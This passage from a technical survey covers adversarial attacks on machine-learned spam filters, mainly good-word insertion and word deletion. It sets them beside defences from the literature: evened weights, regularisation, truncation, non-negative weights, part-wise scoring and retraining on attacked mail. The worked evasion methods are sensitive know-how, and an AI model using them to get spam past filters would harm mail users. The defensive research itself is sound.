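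Dekel and Shamir also consider features that change to nonzero values, but they assume the new values are random and average zero. Such changes mostly cancel out. If 100 features take random values between −1 and 1, a margin of about 24 times the maximum weight is enough to keep the added risk of error below 5%. An attacker who could choose those values might lower the score by up to 100 times the maximum weight. The spammer's good words all lower the score, so the result for random values doesn't apply to them.

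*Convex Learning with Invariances*, by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, extends the training game to a much wider range of changes. The designer specifies which changes the adversary may make and provides a procedure for finding the most damaging one. The worst-case loss is still convex, so the same kind of algorithm can minimise it. In their spam method, FSCALE, the adversary can multiply up to K word counts by factors between l and u, such as 0.5 and 1.5. FDROP is the special case where l = 0 and u = 1.

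The adversary in FSCALE lowers the counts of bad words and raises those of good words. Finding the best combination takes little more than sorting the possible changes by their effect. According to the *Dataset Shift* chapter, FSCALE was more accurate than both FDROP and an SVM on a spam filtering task.

Teo and colleagues mention inserting common words among the spammers' tricks that motivated the method, but FSCALE covers this only if the word is already in the message. Multiplying a count of zero by 1.5 still gives zero, so the adversary can repeat a good word but can't add a new one.

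Their general approach could also cover inserted words. For a filter with 0-or-1 features, the designer could let the adversary delete up to K words and insert up to a fixed number of good ones, then find the exact worst case by ranking the gains from each change. The permitted changes can also depend on the label, so the designer could let the adversary alter spam but not legitimate mail.

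## Does spreading weight over more tokens force the attacker to make more changes?

FDROP favours even weights because its adversary always deletes the most valuable words. A designer can also aim for even weights without simulating an attacker. The number of changes an attacker needs, k, is at least m / w_max, so reducing the largest weight w_max while keeping the margin m the same raises this lower bound.

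In the worked example, the margin is 2.6 and the largest weight is 1.6, so the bound is two changes. Giving each of the five spam words a weight of 0.8 keeps the margin at 2.6. If the designer also changes the weight of "thanks" from −1.1 to −0.8, no single change can lower the score by more than 0.8. The bound is then 2.6 / 0.8 = 3.25, which rounds up to four. Four is also the true minimum, up from two under the original weights.

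### Why smaller weights can make evasion easier

The margin stayed at 2.6 only because the designer raised the weights of "offer", "click" and "now" while lowering the others. If the designer instead lowers every weight above a cap to that cap and leaves the rest alone, the margin shrinks too.

| Largest weight allowed | Margin | Minimum number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3 |
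| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

A cap of 0.8 makes the message harder to disguise, but a cap of 0.5 is no better than no cap, and a cap of 0.3 is worse than no cap. The bias stays at −1.4, so as the cap is lowered, the margin eventually falls faster than the largest weight. At a cap of 0.25, the filter would deliver the message even if the attacker changed nothing.

Keeping the margin up can make the filter block legitimate messages. Suppose a legitimate message contains "click" and "now" and no other word in the vocabulary. It scores −0.6 under the original weights, but 0.2 if both words have a weight of 0.8, so the filter blocks it. The two words originally had low weights because they are only weak evidence of spam.

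A designer can also enlarge spam margins by giving missed spam more weight in training, though this again causes the filter to block more legitimate mail. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reports that penalizing the two kinds of error unequally, along with a suitable penalty on the weights, can make a linear classifier much harder to evade. Whether flatter weights help in practice therefore depends on how they affect the margins and the filtering of legitimate mail, which can't be determined from the bound alone.

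### Averaging filters that read different words

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed even weights as a general defence for linear filters with 0-or-1 features. They argued that spammers wrote the spam in the training data to get past earlier filters, so a word that marks spam almost perfectly in that data may disappear once a new filter relies on it. Spammers can also guess fairly well which words these are. Kolcz and Teo therefore advised against giving very informative words too much weight or weakly informative words too little, while accepting that this might reduce accuracy on unaltered mail.

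One method trains several filters on the same messages, each using a different random subset of the words, and then averages their weights. A strong word and a weaker one often end up in different subsets, so training can't always give the strong word most of the weight and the weaker one little.

Suppose each filter uses a random half of the vocabulary, and "free" gets a weight of 1.6 in every filter that uses it. Its average weight across all the filters is then 0.8, because half of them don't use it. "Offer" gets 0.7 in the quarter of filters that use both words and perhaps 1.5 in the quarter that use "offer" but not "free", so its average is 0.55. "Free" is 2.3 times as strong as "offer" in a filter that uses both words, but only about 1.5 times as strong after averaging. Averaging also shrinks all the weights, but that alone doesn't affect how many changes the attacker must make if the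 margins shrink in proportion.

The average of several linear filters is itself a linear filter, so it classifies mail as quickly as a single one. The attacker still has only one set of weights to overcome, so any benefit from averaging has to come from the new weights. Some researchers had argued that combined classifiers are safer because an attacker must evade more than one of them. That argument doesn't apply to averaged linear filters, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, found no clear evidence for it in earlier work.

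### Bagging and random subspaces on spam

Biggio and colleagues noticed that Kolcz and Teo's averaging is very similar to the random subspace method, an established way to improve accuracy. They tested it alongside bagging, which gives every filter the full vocabulary but a different sample of the training messages. Each sample is drawn at random with replacement, so it repeats some messages and omits others.

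To measure how evenly a filter spreads its weight, they took F(k), the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the k largest weights, which Kolcz and Teo had introduced. They condensed it into a single number:

E = [2 / (n − 1)] × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

E is 0 when only one weight is nonzero and 1 when all the weights have the same size. For the five spam words in the example, E is 0.625 with the original weights and 1 with equal weights.

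The experiments used the TREC 2007 emails and two kinds of filter. One was a word filter with 20,000 features, trained on 20,000 emails and tested on the next 20,000. The other was SpamAssassin, which Biggio and colleagues treated as a linear filter whose features are the outcomes of 549 tests, such as whether a header has a typical defect. SpamAssassin's developers adjust its weights by hand because they don't consider automatically learned weights reliable enough.

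The table shows how combinations of ten filters perform without an attack. Each filter is trained on half of the messages (bagging) or half of the features (random subspaces). Detection is the average share of spam caught at false positive rates up to 10%.

| Weights | Word filter: detection | Word filter: E | SpamAssassin: detection | SpamAssassin: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.4% | 0.31 | 98.4% | 0.20 |
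| Logistic regression, bagging | 99.6% | 0.34 | 98.0% | 0.20 |
| Logistic regression, random subspaces | 99.6% | 0.33 | 97.8% | 0.26 |
| SVM | 99.3% | 0.23 | 98.3% | 0.15 |
| SVM, bagging | 99.7% | 0.26 | 98.5% | 0.15 |
| SVM, random subspaces | 99.3% | 0.24 | 97.0% | 0.31 |
| Set by hand | – | – | 97.4% | 0.60 |

In the word filter, bagging made the weights slightly more even and slightly raised detection on unaltered mail. It also made both the SVM and logistic regression harder to evade at every setting tested. Random subspaces made logistic regression slightly harder to evade, except with only five filters. They never made the SVM harder to evade, including when its weights became more even.

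The attacker's knowledge affected the number of changes needed much more than bagging or random subspaces did. An attacker who knew every weight could reduce the logistic regression filters' average detection to 80% with fewer than 20 changes per message, with or without these methods. The same reduction took more than 60 changes when Biggio and colleagues partly scrambled the attacker's ranking of the words, and more than 400 when they put the words in random order. Even with the random order, the attacker had to know which words were good and which were bad, because the simulation made only changes that lowered the score.

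The results for SpamAssassin were nearly the reverse. Random subspaces almost always made it harder to evade, while bagging made little difference. Biggio and colleagues' explanation is that only nine of the tests, all based on SpamAssassin's own text classifier, are highly informative. Bagging gives every filter all nine, and the filters then rely on them. With random subspaces, some filters get few or none of the nine and have to learn from the other 540.

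The hand-set weights were far more even than the learned ones, and under the strongest attack they performed much better than a single SVM or logistic regression filter. Random subspaces matched them at large budgets and sometimes did better. Without an attack, however, the hand-set weights missed an average of 2.6% of spam, compared with 1.6% for logistic regression. Some of that gap may be because the other weights were trained on TREC mail and the hand-set weights were not.

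The advantage disappeared against an attacker who knew less. The learned weights did about as well as the hand-set ones when the attacker's ranking was partly scrambled, and better when it was random. An attacker choosing at random seldom hits the few tests that matter most to a filter with uneven weights, but almost any useful change affects a filter with even weights. Spreading the weight therefore mainly protects against well-informed attackers, such as those who can send the filter thousands of test messages.

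E ignores the margin, the bias, and which changes the attacker can make, so it shouldn't be treated as a measure of robustness. A filter with 20,000 equal weights and one good word with an enormous weight would have an E close to 1, and an attacker who found that word would need to add only that word.

### What each penalty does to the weights

Averaging makes weights more even only as a side effect, while regularisation acts on them directly. Three penalties are common:

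- L1 is the sum of the absolute weights.
- L2, the penalty in a standard SVM, is based on the sum of the squared weights.
- L-infinity is the largest absolute weight.

The table applies them to three filters that all have a bias of −1.4 and give the example message a score of 2.6. The "sparse" filter ignores every spam word except "free".

| Weights of the five spam words | L1 | Sum of squares (L2) | L-infinity | Deletions needed |
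|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 4.0 for "free", 0 for the rest | 4.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Original: from 1.6 to 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Equal: 0.8 each | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all three, because a unit of weight adds the same amount wherever it goes. Training therefore puts weight on the words that reduce errors most and leaves many others at exactly zero. The resulting sparse filter uses less memory and time.

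An L2 penalty discourages very large weights but hardly penalises small ones, so few weights end up at exactly zero. An L-infinity penalty depends only on the largest weight, so once one word has a weight of 0.8, raising the others to 0.8 adds nothing to the penalty. If the L-infinity penalty is strong enough, most weights tend to end up at the same small maximum. Dekel and Shamir used this cap.

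With a stronger L2 penalty, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words to evade Lowd and Meek's maxent filter. Globerson and Roweis still argued for FDROP, partly because they considered regularisation too generic a way to spread weight.

### Few large changes or many tiny ones

Which penalty is best depends on the attack. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, base their analysis on a theorem that Xu, Caramanis and Mannor published in 2009. In this theorem, an adversary can shift the feature values of the training messages, as long as the sizes of all the shifts add up to no more than c. The defender wants the weights with the lowest total hinge loss after the worst shifts. Provided that no linear filter classifies all the training messages correctly, this is the same problem as minimising

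c × (penalty on the weights) + (sum of the ordinary hinge losses)

The penalty is the most that a shift of size 1 can change a score, so it depends on how one measures size. If size is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features, the adversary does best by putting the whole shift on the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the penalty is the L-infinity norm of the weights. If size is the largest change to any one feature, the adversary can shift every feature at once, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm. If size is straight-line distance, the penalty is the L2 norm.

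The two problems match because shifts with a total size of c can raise the total loss by at most c times the penalty, and the adversary can always reach this limit. It does so by using the whole budget on a message that the filter already gets wrong, where any further drop in the score for the correct class raises the loss by the same amount.

This also explains how a sparse filter can be weak against one attack and strong against another. Suppose one filter has ten weights of 1 and a second has 10,000 weights of 0.05. An attacker who can fully change ten features lowers the first filter's score by 10 and the second's by 0.5. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 lowers the first score by 1 and the second by 50.

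Changing every feature slightly makes sense as an attack on images, where the changes may be invisible. A token is either in an email or not, so a spam filter with 0-or-1 features gains little from resisting tiny changes. A sparse filter's resistance to them therefore does little to make up for its weakness against attacks that change a few heavily weighted tokens.

(Sparsity in the data is a different matter. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) shows that if only K of a signal's N components are nonzero, a filtering step that exploits this reduces the effect of many tiny changes on a linear classifier by a factor of roughly K/N. The theory concerns small changes, not whole tokens that appear or disappear.)

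The theorem supports using the L-infinity norm against a spammer who changes a few words, but it doesn't establish how many changes the filter will withstand. The theorem's adversary has one budget for the entire training set and could use all of it on a single message, while a spammer can alter every message up to the same limit. The theorem's adversary can also make fractional changes and alter legitimate mail.

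### Testing the penalties on spam and malware

Demontis and colleagues trained SVMs with five penalties on TREC 2007 emails, using the 200 most informative words as features. They drew 500 legitimate and 500 spam emails at random, trained on half and tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The attacker knew all the weights and could insert or delete words.

The SVM with the L-infinity penalty was the hardest to evade, and its detection fell more gradually than the standard SVM's as the budget grew. This is the best direct evidence that capping the largest weight helps a spam filter. But the filter used only 200 words, and each test set had 250 spam messages, so it is hard to know how large the advantage would be for a filter with 20,000 features, like the word filters in the bagging experiments.

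The strength of the penalty also matters. Demontis and colleagues chose it mainly for detection on ordinary mail, but they also gave each filter some credit for even weights and for weights equal to zero.

They also proposed an "octagonal" penalty that mixes L1 and L-infinity:

(1 − ρ) × (sum of absolute weights) + ρ × (largest absolute weight)

Raising ρ towards 1 makes the filter's weights more even, and lowering it towards 0 makes them sparser. In the experiments, this filter used far fewer features than the L-infinity filter and was still reasonably hard to evade. Giving up some resistance to evasion for a smaller filter could be worthwhile on a phone, where memory and processing time are limited, but there is less reason to do so on a mail server.

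A second test, on PDF files that contained malware, shows again why overall evenness can mislead. Each feature was the number of times one of 114 keywords appeared in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing one might break the file. The octagonal SVM had less even weights than the standard SVM, yet it was harder to evade. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to their evenness measure, which covers every weight even though this attacker could only add keywords.

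The same applies to a spammer who only adds good words. A designer should look at the good words and the bad words separately to judge whether the weights are even enough.

Demontis and colleagues also attacked images of handwritten digits. The L-infinity and octagonal SVMs were more robust when the attacker changed a few pixels a lot, while the standard SVM and one that combined L1 with L2 were more robust when the attacker changed many pixels slightly, measured by straight-line distance. The theorem predicts this, but the published comparison demonstrates it on only a single image of a 9.

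### Discarding the largest and smallest contributions

All these methods change the weights but keep the plain sum. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) change the sum itself in *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*. Their attacker can set up to k features to any numerical value. Every linear classifier fails completely against such an attacker, however evenly it spreads its weights, because one sufficiently extreme value outweighs all the other features.

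Their defence, truncation, calculates each feature's contribution wᵢxᵢ, sorts the contributions, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. An extreme value ends up among the discarded contributions. Delgosha and colleagues prove that after any k changes, the truncated sum differs from the original untruncated sum by at most

8k × (largest absolute contribution in the original message)

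This limit doesn't depend on the attacker's values. An altered value can do damage only if the truncation doesn't remove it, and it avoids removal only if it lies within the range of the unaltered values.

One model for finding how many changes such a classifier can withstand has d features, each slightly higher on average for one class than for the other, with normally distributed variation. If all the features are equally informative, the threshold is close to √d changes. If the attacker can make far fewer changes than that, truncation brings the error rate close to the best achievable without an attack, once d is large enough. No classifier does better than guessing if the attacker can make far more.

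The square root arises because each feature carries little information about the class. For the overall error rate to stay constant as d grows, the average difference between the classes on each feature must shrink in proportion to 1/√d. An attacker can then give a feature the same distribution in both classes by replacing its value in a share of cases also roughly proportional to 1/√d. Doing this independently for all d features takes about d × 1/√d = √d changes per example.

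For a filter with 290,000 features, like the ones Lowd and Meek attacked, √d is about 540. It would be wrong to conclude that truncation could protect such a filter against hundreds of changes. In the same model, Delgosha and colleagues' guarantee for a given number of features is

error ≤ 1/√(2 log d) + Φ̄(1 − 16k√(2 log d)/√d)

where Φ̄(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best possible error rate without an attack is Φ̄(1), about 16%. With 290,000 features, the formula guarantees an error rate below 50% only for up to three changes, and with 20,000 features it guarantees nothing even for one. Truncation may perform much better than this, since the formula is a worst-case limit with generous constants, but the theory only promises protection near √d for extremely large d.

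Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, found the same √d threshold without assuming a bell curve. Their result still requires that the features vary independently with the same distribution, and that each can take any real value. Words in a 0-or-1 filter meet neither condition.

### When the best features are worth ignoring

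Truncation alone isn't always enough in the 2021 model. Suppose one of a million features is about ten times as informative as each of the others. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a truncating classifier can withstand roughly 100 changes if it uses this feature and roughly 1,000 if it doesn't. The guarantee depends on the largest original contribution, so one dominant feature weakens it for the whole message. Delgosha and colleagues therefore remove the most informative features before truncation, in a step called filtration.

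This is the extreme case of Kolcz and Teo's advice, in which the strongest words get a weight of zero. Removing those words hardly affects accuracy if only a few features stand out, but if a small group of features holds much of the information, the classifier has to give up accuracy on unaltered data to withstand larger attacks. For this reason, some versions of the model have no sharp threshold, and the best achievable error rises steadily with the attacker's budget.

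Choosing which features to remove can take a lot of computation, as *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out, whereas truncation requires little more than sorting. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) avoid the search by keeping all the features and training the truncated classifier's weights on successful attacks. They prove that the best weights for a truncated linear classifier withstand nearly as many changes as any classifier could, again for very large d and independent features. They also tested neural networks on images and found that training on attacks gave little protection without truncation in the first layer. They didn't test their method on spam.

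### Truncation in a word filter

Truncation is less attractive for email than in these models because most of the vocabulary is missing from any given message, so most contributions in a 0-or-1 filter are zero. A spam message with no good words has no negative contributions to discard, so truncation only removes the strongest evidence of spam.

With k = 1, the filter discards the example message's largest contribution, from "free", and its smallest, which is zero. If the bias stays at −1.4, the margin falls from 2.6 to 1.0. One inserted good word now has no effect, because the filter discards it as the smallest contribution. But the attacker needs only three insertions to get the message through, compared with four against the untruncated filter, or two deletions instead of three. With k = 5, truncation would remove all five spam words.

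As with the capped weights, the largest useful gain has fallen, but the margin has fallen further. Retraining the weights and the bias for the truncated sum might recover some of the loss. Short messages would remain a problem because they have few words to lose.

Truncation helps a filter more if the filter counts repeated words, because one feature can then make an enormous contribution. In Guillion and Graham-Cumming's attack on POPFile, 1,000 copies of "one" lowered the log odds of spam by about 143. Discarding the most negative contribution would cancel the whole attack. The spammer would then have to repeat a second word too. In general, defeating a filter that discards the k most negative contributions would require repeating k + 1 different words.

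## Can a defender make inserted good words useless?

Spreading the weight more evenly across words may force a spammer to insert more good words, but inserting enough of them still gets the message through. Other defences try to remove the benefit of inserting good words, either by changing how the filter uses them or by training it on spam that already contains them.

### Forbidding negative weights

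A defender can make inserted good words useless by training the filter with every weight constrained to be zero or higher. Inserting a missing token i adds wᵢ to the score, so if no weight is negative, no number of insertions can lower the score. Deleting token i still lowers the score by wᵢ, so the constraint doesn't protect against deletions.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* trains the filter in the usual small steps but resets any negative weight to zero after each step. The bias has to be negative, because otherwise the filter would block every message. Good words still help set the bias during training, but the filter ignores them when it classifies new mail.

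Giving good words no weight can hurt legitimate senders. In the example filter, with its bias of −1.4, a legitimate email containing "offer", "click", "now", "thanks" and "report" scores −1.8. If "thanks" and "report" count for nothing, it scores 0.1 and the filter blocks it. Lowering the bias to −2.0 would let the email through, but would also cut the spam message's margin from 2.6 to 2.0. An attacker could then get the spam past the filter by deleting only "free" and "pills", instead of the three words needed before.

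*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* compares logistic regression filters with and without the condition on mail from TREC 2006 and TREC 2007. Each filter used the 10,000 most common words, and the attacker knew all the weights.

| | 2006, ordinary | 2006, no negative weights | 2007, ordinary | 2007, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% |
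| Spam caught without attack | 99.3% | 82.0% | 99.9% | 94.0% |
| Share of blocked mail that is spam | 97.4% | 91.2% | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Good words that get all spam through | 7 | Impossible | 4 | Impossible |

The defence stopped the attack completely, but it raised the share of misclassified messages in the 2007 mail from 0.3% to 6.4%. If the test mail had the same mix of spam and legitimate messages as the whole collection, the published figures imply that the restricted filters blocked about 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7% in 2007. The ordinary 2007 filter blocked about 0.2%. Raising the threshold would protect more legitimate mail but let through more spam, and the restricted filters already missed 18% of spam in 2006 and 6% in 2007.

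The paper defends the loss of accuracy partly by arguing that the added errors are mostly missed attacks, which are more tolerable in security products than false alarms. The malware results support this fairly well, but the spam results do not. The paper also suggests keeping both filters and switching to the restricted one during an attack, perhaps when that filter's confidence is low. A mail provider constantly receives both altered and unaltered messages, so it would have to choose a filter for each message, and the paper does not test how often it would choose correctly.

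The guarantee also depends on the score being a plain sum. In the malware tests, a neural network with no negative weights should have been immune to added content, but 0.6% of the altered files still got past it. The network had learned to raise the malware score slightly for the padding after the end of a file, and the added bytes replaced some of that padding, so the insertion in effect deleted a bad feature.

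Similar gaps can occur in email. If the filter rescales messages by length, four added zero-weight words are enough to get the example message through. If it scores word pairs, putting any word between "free" and "pills" removes that pair.

Even without such gaps, the spammer can still delete content. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* argues that forcing spammers to do this is worthwhile, because removing content takes more effort than adding it. The argument is convincing for words that the offer needs, but less so if the spammer can break up those words with invisible characters.

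### Judging parts of a message separately

A filter can keep its negative weights and still limit the damage from inserted words by scoring the parts of a message separately. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) divides each message into parts, called instances, and treats the message as spam if at least one part is spam. Training requires labels only for whole messages.

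Their filter gives each part j a score sⱼ using logistic regression, then combines the parts:

P(legitimate) = ∏ⱼ 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ))

P(spam) = 1 − P(legitimate)

Suppose a spammer adds "thanks", "report", "Tuesday" and "regards" after the example advertisement. The message scores −0.4, so the ordinary filter delivers it. A filter that scores the advertisement and the added words separately, with the same bias for each, gives them 2.6 and −4.4. The advertisement has a 7% chance of being legitimate, and the added words can't raise that figure, because the filter multiplies the two probabilities and neither can be larger than 1. This filter therefore rates the message as 93% likely to be spam.

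Everything depends on whether the filter can separate the spam from the added words. Jorgensen and his co-authors tried four methods:

- Split-half cuts the message in the middle.
- Split-term sorts its words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, according to how often they occurred in each class of training mail.
- Split-projection measures how far the message points towards a typical spam message and a typical legitimate one, and makes a part from each.
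- Split-subtraction subtracts the average spam message to make one part and the average legitimate message to make the other.

The experiment used 36,674 emails from TREC 2006, sorted by date and divided into 11 groups. Each filter trained on one group and classified the next, using 500 features. The attack inserted up to 500 good words into half of the spam messages. The words came from a list of 1,000 that were much more common in the collection's legitimate mail than in its spam. Only about 10% of the inserted words were among the filter's features, so inserting 500 words changed roughly 50 features.

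The table shows the share of spam caught. The last column is an estimate for the altered half alone, assuming each filter still caught the unaltered half at its original rate.

| Filter | No words added | 500 words added to half the spam | Altered messages only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% | 89% |
| Split-half | 97.2% | 67.3% | 37% |
| Split-projection | 93.8% | 60.7% | 28% |
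| Split-subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 15% |
| SVM | 98.4% | 53.1% | 8% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 2% |

Split-term worked far better than the others because it put good words in their own group, which left the spam-like group unchanged. Split-subtraction hardly helped, probably because both parts still contain every word in the message. Split-projection has a similar weakness, since words that are much more common in legitimate mail make a message's vector point less towards typical spam.

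These detection rates come from very aggressive thresholds, set so that 90% of blocked messages were spam. In a collection that is about two-thirds spam, a filter that catches 96% of the spam at this setting also blocks about a fifth of legitimate mail. Because the 90% share is fixed, a filter that catches more spam can also block more legitimate mail.

The area under the full ROC curve avoids this problem, and split-term still does best on it under heavy attack. With 500 added words, the area was 0.933 for split-term and 0.702 for logistic regression, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But without an attack, split-term scored only 0.946, against 0.981 for logistic regression. The best choice among the seven filters therefore depends on how many words spammers add. Logistic regression scored highest with up to 20 added words, split-half with 30 to 50, and split-term with 100 or more.

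Some of split-term's accuracy comes from good words, which an attacker can insert. When Jorgensen and colleagues discarded the neutral and legitimate-looking groups, added good words had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of the spam. Logistic regression trained only on spam-like words caught at most 72.3%. The full split-term filter presumably treated a shortage of good words as one sign of spam. A spammer can remove that sign by inserting good words, but can't cancel the evidence in the spam-like group.

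A harsher test gave a similar figure. The attacker knew the training messages and the selected features, and added to every spam message all the good words the filter used. Split-term still caught 74.3% of the spam, but only 77.2% of the messages it blocked were spam. Logistic regression caught 5.7% of the spam. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters, including split-term, defeated for practical purposes.

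An attacker who knows the filter uses split-half can spread good words throughout the message. Inserting three good words before and after every six words of the original reduced split-half's detection from 67.3% to 50.6%. A very long block of good words at the end also works, because the cut falls inside the block and leaves good words in both halves. Word order makes no difference to split-term, so the attacker has to disguise the bad words or replace them with words from another group.

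A cruder way to separate good words from the spam is to read only the start of a message. Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a filter that classifies mail by how well it compresses alongside known spam and known legitimate mail. With its default limit of the first 2,500 bytes, good words added at the end did fairly little damage. When it read 10,000 bytes, detection fell to 62.7%. A spammer could get around the shorter limit by putting the good words first.

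### Retraining on attacked mail

Many filters already retrain on recent mail, which can make good words less useful. Suppose "meeting" appears in 50 of 1,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 1,000 spam messages. Ignoring the small effect of absent words, naive Bayes gives it a weight of log(1/50), or about −3.9. If spammers start using it and the filter retrains on mail in which 100 of 1,000 spam messages contain it, the weight becomes log(100/50), or about 0.7, so adding "meeting" now makes spam easier to catch.

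Lowd and Meek tested this with their two Hotmail filters. They split their 10,000 test messages in half and added up to 100 words from First-N or Best-N lists to each spam message in one half, as in their test of the active attacks. If 100 words were not enough to get a message past the filter, they left it unaltered. They then retrained each filter on that half plus the original 500,000 messages, and measured how much spam it blocked in the other half.

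The 5,000 new messages would have had little influence on the weights alongside 500,000 old ones, so Lowd and Meek included several copies of each. They tried between 1 and 100 copies and chose the number that worked best on altered and unaltered test messages combined, which may make the results slightly too favourable.

The table shows the reduction in blocked spam compared with the original filter when nobody is attacking. A negative number means the filter blocked more spam than before.

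| Filter and word list | Attack before retraining | Attack after retraining | No attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, First-N | 62.52% | −0.02% | −0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, Best-N | 87.22% | −1.38% | −1.38% |
| Maxent, First-N | 99.76% | −0.30% | −0.60% |
| Maxent, Best-N | 99.94% | 0.15% | −0.90% |

Retraining almost eliminated the damage, even for the maxent filter.

But Lowd and Meek had the attacker use the same word lists before and after retraining, without querying the retrained filter for new good words. The result therefore shows that a filter can learn to recognise a known list, but leaves open whether it can withstand a new one. Building a First-N list against the original filters had taken only a few thousand queries. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that the outcome depends on which side reacts faster, and said they assumed and hoped it would be the defender.

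Jorgensen and colleagues found the same effect. After they added 10 good words to half of the training spam, logistic regression caught about 75% of the spam in the 500-word attack, up from 56.7%. When they added 30 or more words to the training spam, adding good words to new spam made the filter more likely to catch it. The good words added to the training and test spam came from the same list, and they too warned that this overlap isn't guaranteed in practice. Training on attacked spam made split-term slightly worse, although it was still the best filter after the 10-word retraining.

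Dalvi and colleagues simulated a contest in which both sides kept adapting. In each round, the attacker learned a naive Bayes copy of the current filter and used it to choose the best good words to add. As those words became common in spam, they lost their negative weights, so the attacker switched to others in the next round. The old words then became rare in spam and regained their negative weights, which made them worth inserting again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

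Each new copy of the filter in this simulation learned only from the latest round of mail. A filter that also kept attacked messages from earlier rounds would probably retain what it learned from them for longer. It would still have to wait for someone to label new spam, which Li and Vorobeychik consider a serious weakness because evasion is fast and labelling is expensive. A filter that keeps treating ordinary words as signs of spam can also harm legitimate senders, as the poisoning attack on SpamBayes showed.

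### Anticipating the attacker's best response

A defender could save time by calculating spammers' responses in advance. Dalvi and colleagues model this as a game between a spammer and a filter. The spammer gains 20 units for each message that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses 1 unit for each word added. The filter gains 1 unit for a correct verdict and loses 1 for delivering spam, but 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message.

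The spammer first finds the cheapest way to get each blocked message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and gives up if it costs too much. The defender then adjusts the filter on the assumption that the spammer has done exactly this. For a message x′ that arrives, the adjusted probability is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) + I(x′) × P(x′ | spam)

The sum covers every original message x that the spammer would have changed into x′. I(x′) is 1 if the spammer would have sent x′ without changing it, and 0 otherwise. The probability that a legitimate sender writes x′ stays the same.

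In the example, the ordinary filter delivers the advertisement once the spammer has added the four good words. The adjusted filter also accounts for the original advertisement, which is much more typical of spam and which the spammer would have turned into this exact message. It therefore gives the message a much higher probability of being spam.

Checking every possible original message would take far too long, but the search is smaller if the attacker adds no more words than necessary. Removing any one of the added words would then get the message blocked again, so the filter needs to consider only changes with this property. The search took less than 5 milliseconds per message.

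The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed, at the lowest and highest penalties for blocking legitimate mail.

| Attack | Ordinary filter, penalty 10 | Adjusted filter, penalty 10 | Ordinary filter, penalty 1,000 | Adjusted filter, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 165 | – |
| Add words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Add words, cost by length | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
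| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

When the attacker inserted words, the adjusted filter missed almost exactly as many spam messages as the ordinary filter had missed with no attack, and it blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages. Synonyms were harder to counter, but the adjusted filter still more than halved the number of missed spam messages at the lower penalty. It blocked one legitimate message in the synonym tests.

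Lowd and Meek objected to the assumption that the attacker has complete knowledge. They also objected to the assumptions that the attacker responds perfectly and doesn't know that the defender has adjusted the filter.

Suppose a spammer sends the example advertisement unchanged. The ordinary filter blocks it, and disguising it would reduce the spammer's gain of 20 units by only 4. The adjusted filter is built on the assumption that a spammer would have disguised it, so I(x′) is 0. The spammer also wouldn't have turned any other message into this one, because an altered message always gets past the ordinary filter. The formula therefore gives the advertisement a probability of zero under spam, and the filter delivers it. The same reasoning explains why the adjusted filter blocked fewer legitimate messages in the tests, where every spammer behaved as predicted.

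A spammer can also evade the adjusted filter by adding slightly more good words than necessary. If the spammer adds two more with weights of −0.5 each, for six in total, the score falls from −0.4 to −1.4. Removing any one good word, even "thanks", would leave the score below zero. The predicted attacker would never have sent such a message, so the adjusted filter treats it as ordinary mail and delivers it, although it blocks the version with four good words.

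A practical version would have to allow for spammers who don't alter their messages and spammers who alter them more than necessary. The formula could include a mix of attackers, but the defender would then have to estimate how common each kind is.

### Retraining against every new attack

Li and Vorobeychik instead choose the filter's weights knowing that the attacker will respond to the final filter. They treat each spam message in the training data as the message its sender would ideally like to send. For any set of weights, the sender looks for the cheapest altered version that gets through. If that version costs more than the sender's budget, the original goes out unchanged. The defender minimises

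(loss on legitimate mail) + (loss on spam after the attacker's response) + (penalty on the weights)

For linear filters with 0-or-1 features, they wrote this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. To make the program manageable, they grouped the spam into 100 clusters and added possible attacks a few at a time. Even then, it was practical only for dozens of features, far too few for a normal word filter.

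Their faster method, RAD, works with any learning algorithm and can handle thousands of features:

1. Train a filter on the original messages.
2. Find the attacker's best response for every spam message.
3. Add any new altered messages to the training data, labelled as spam, and keep the originals.
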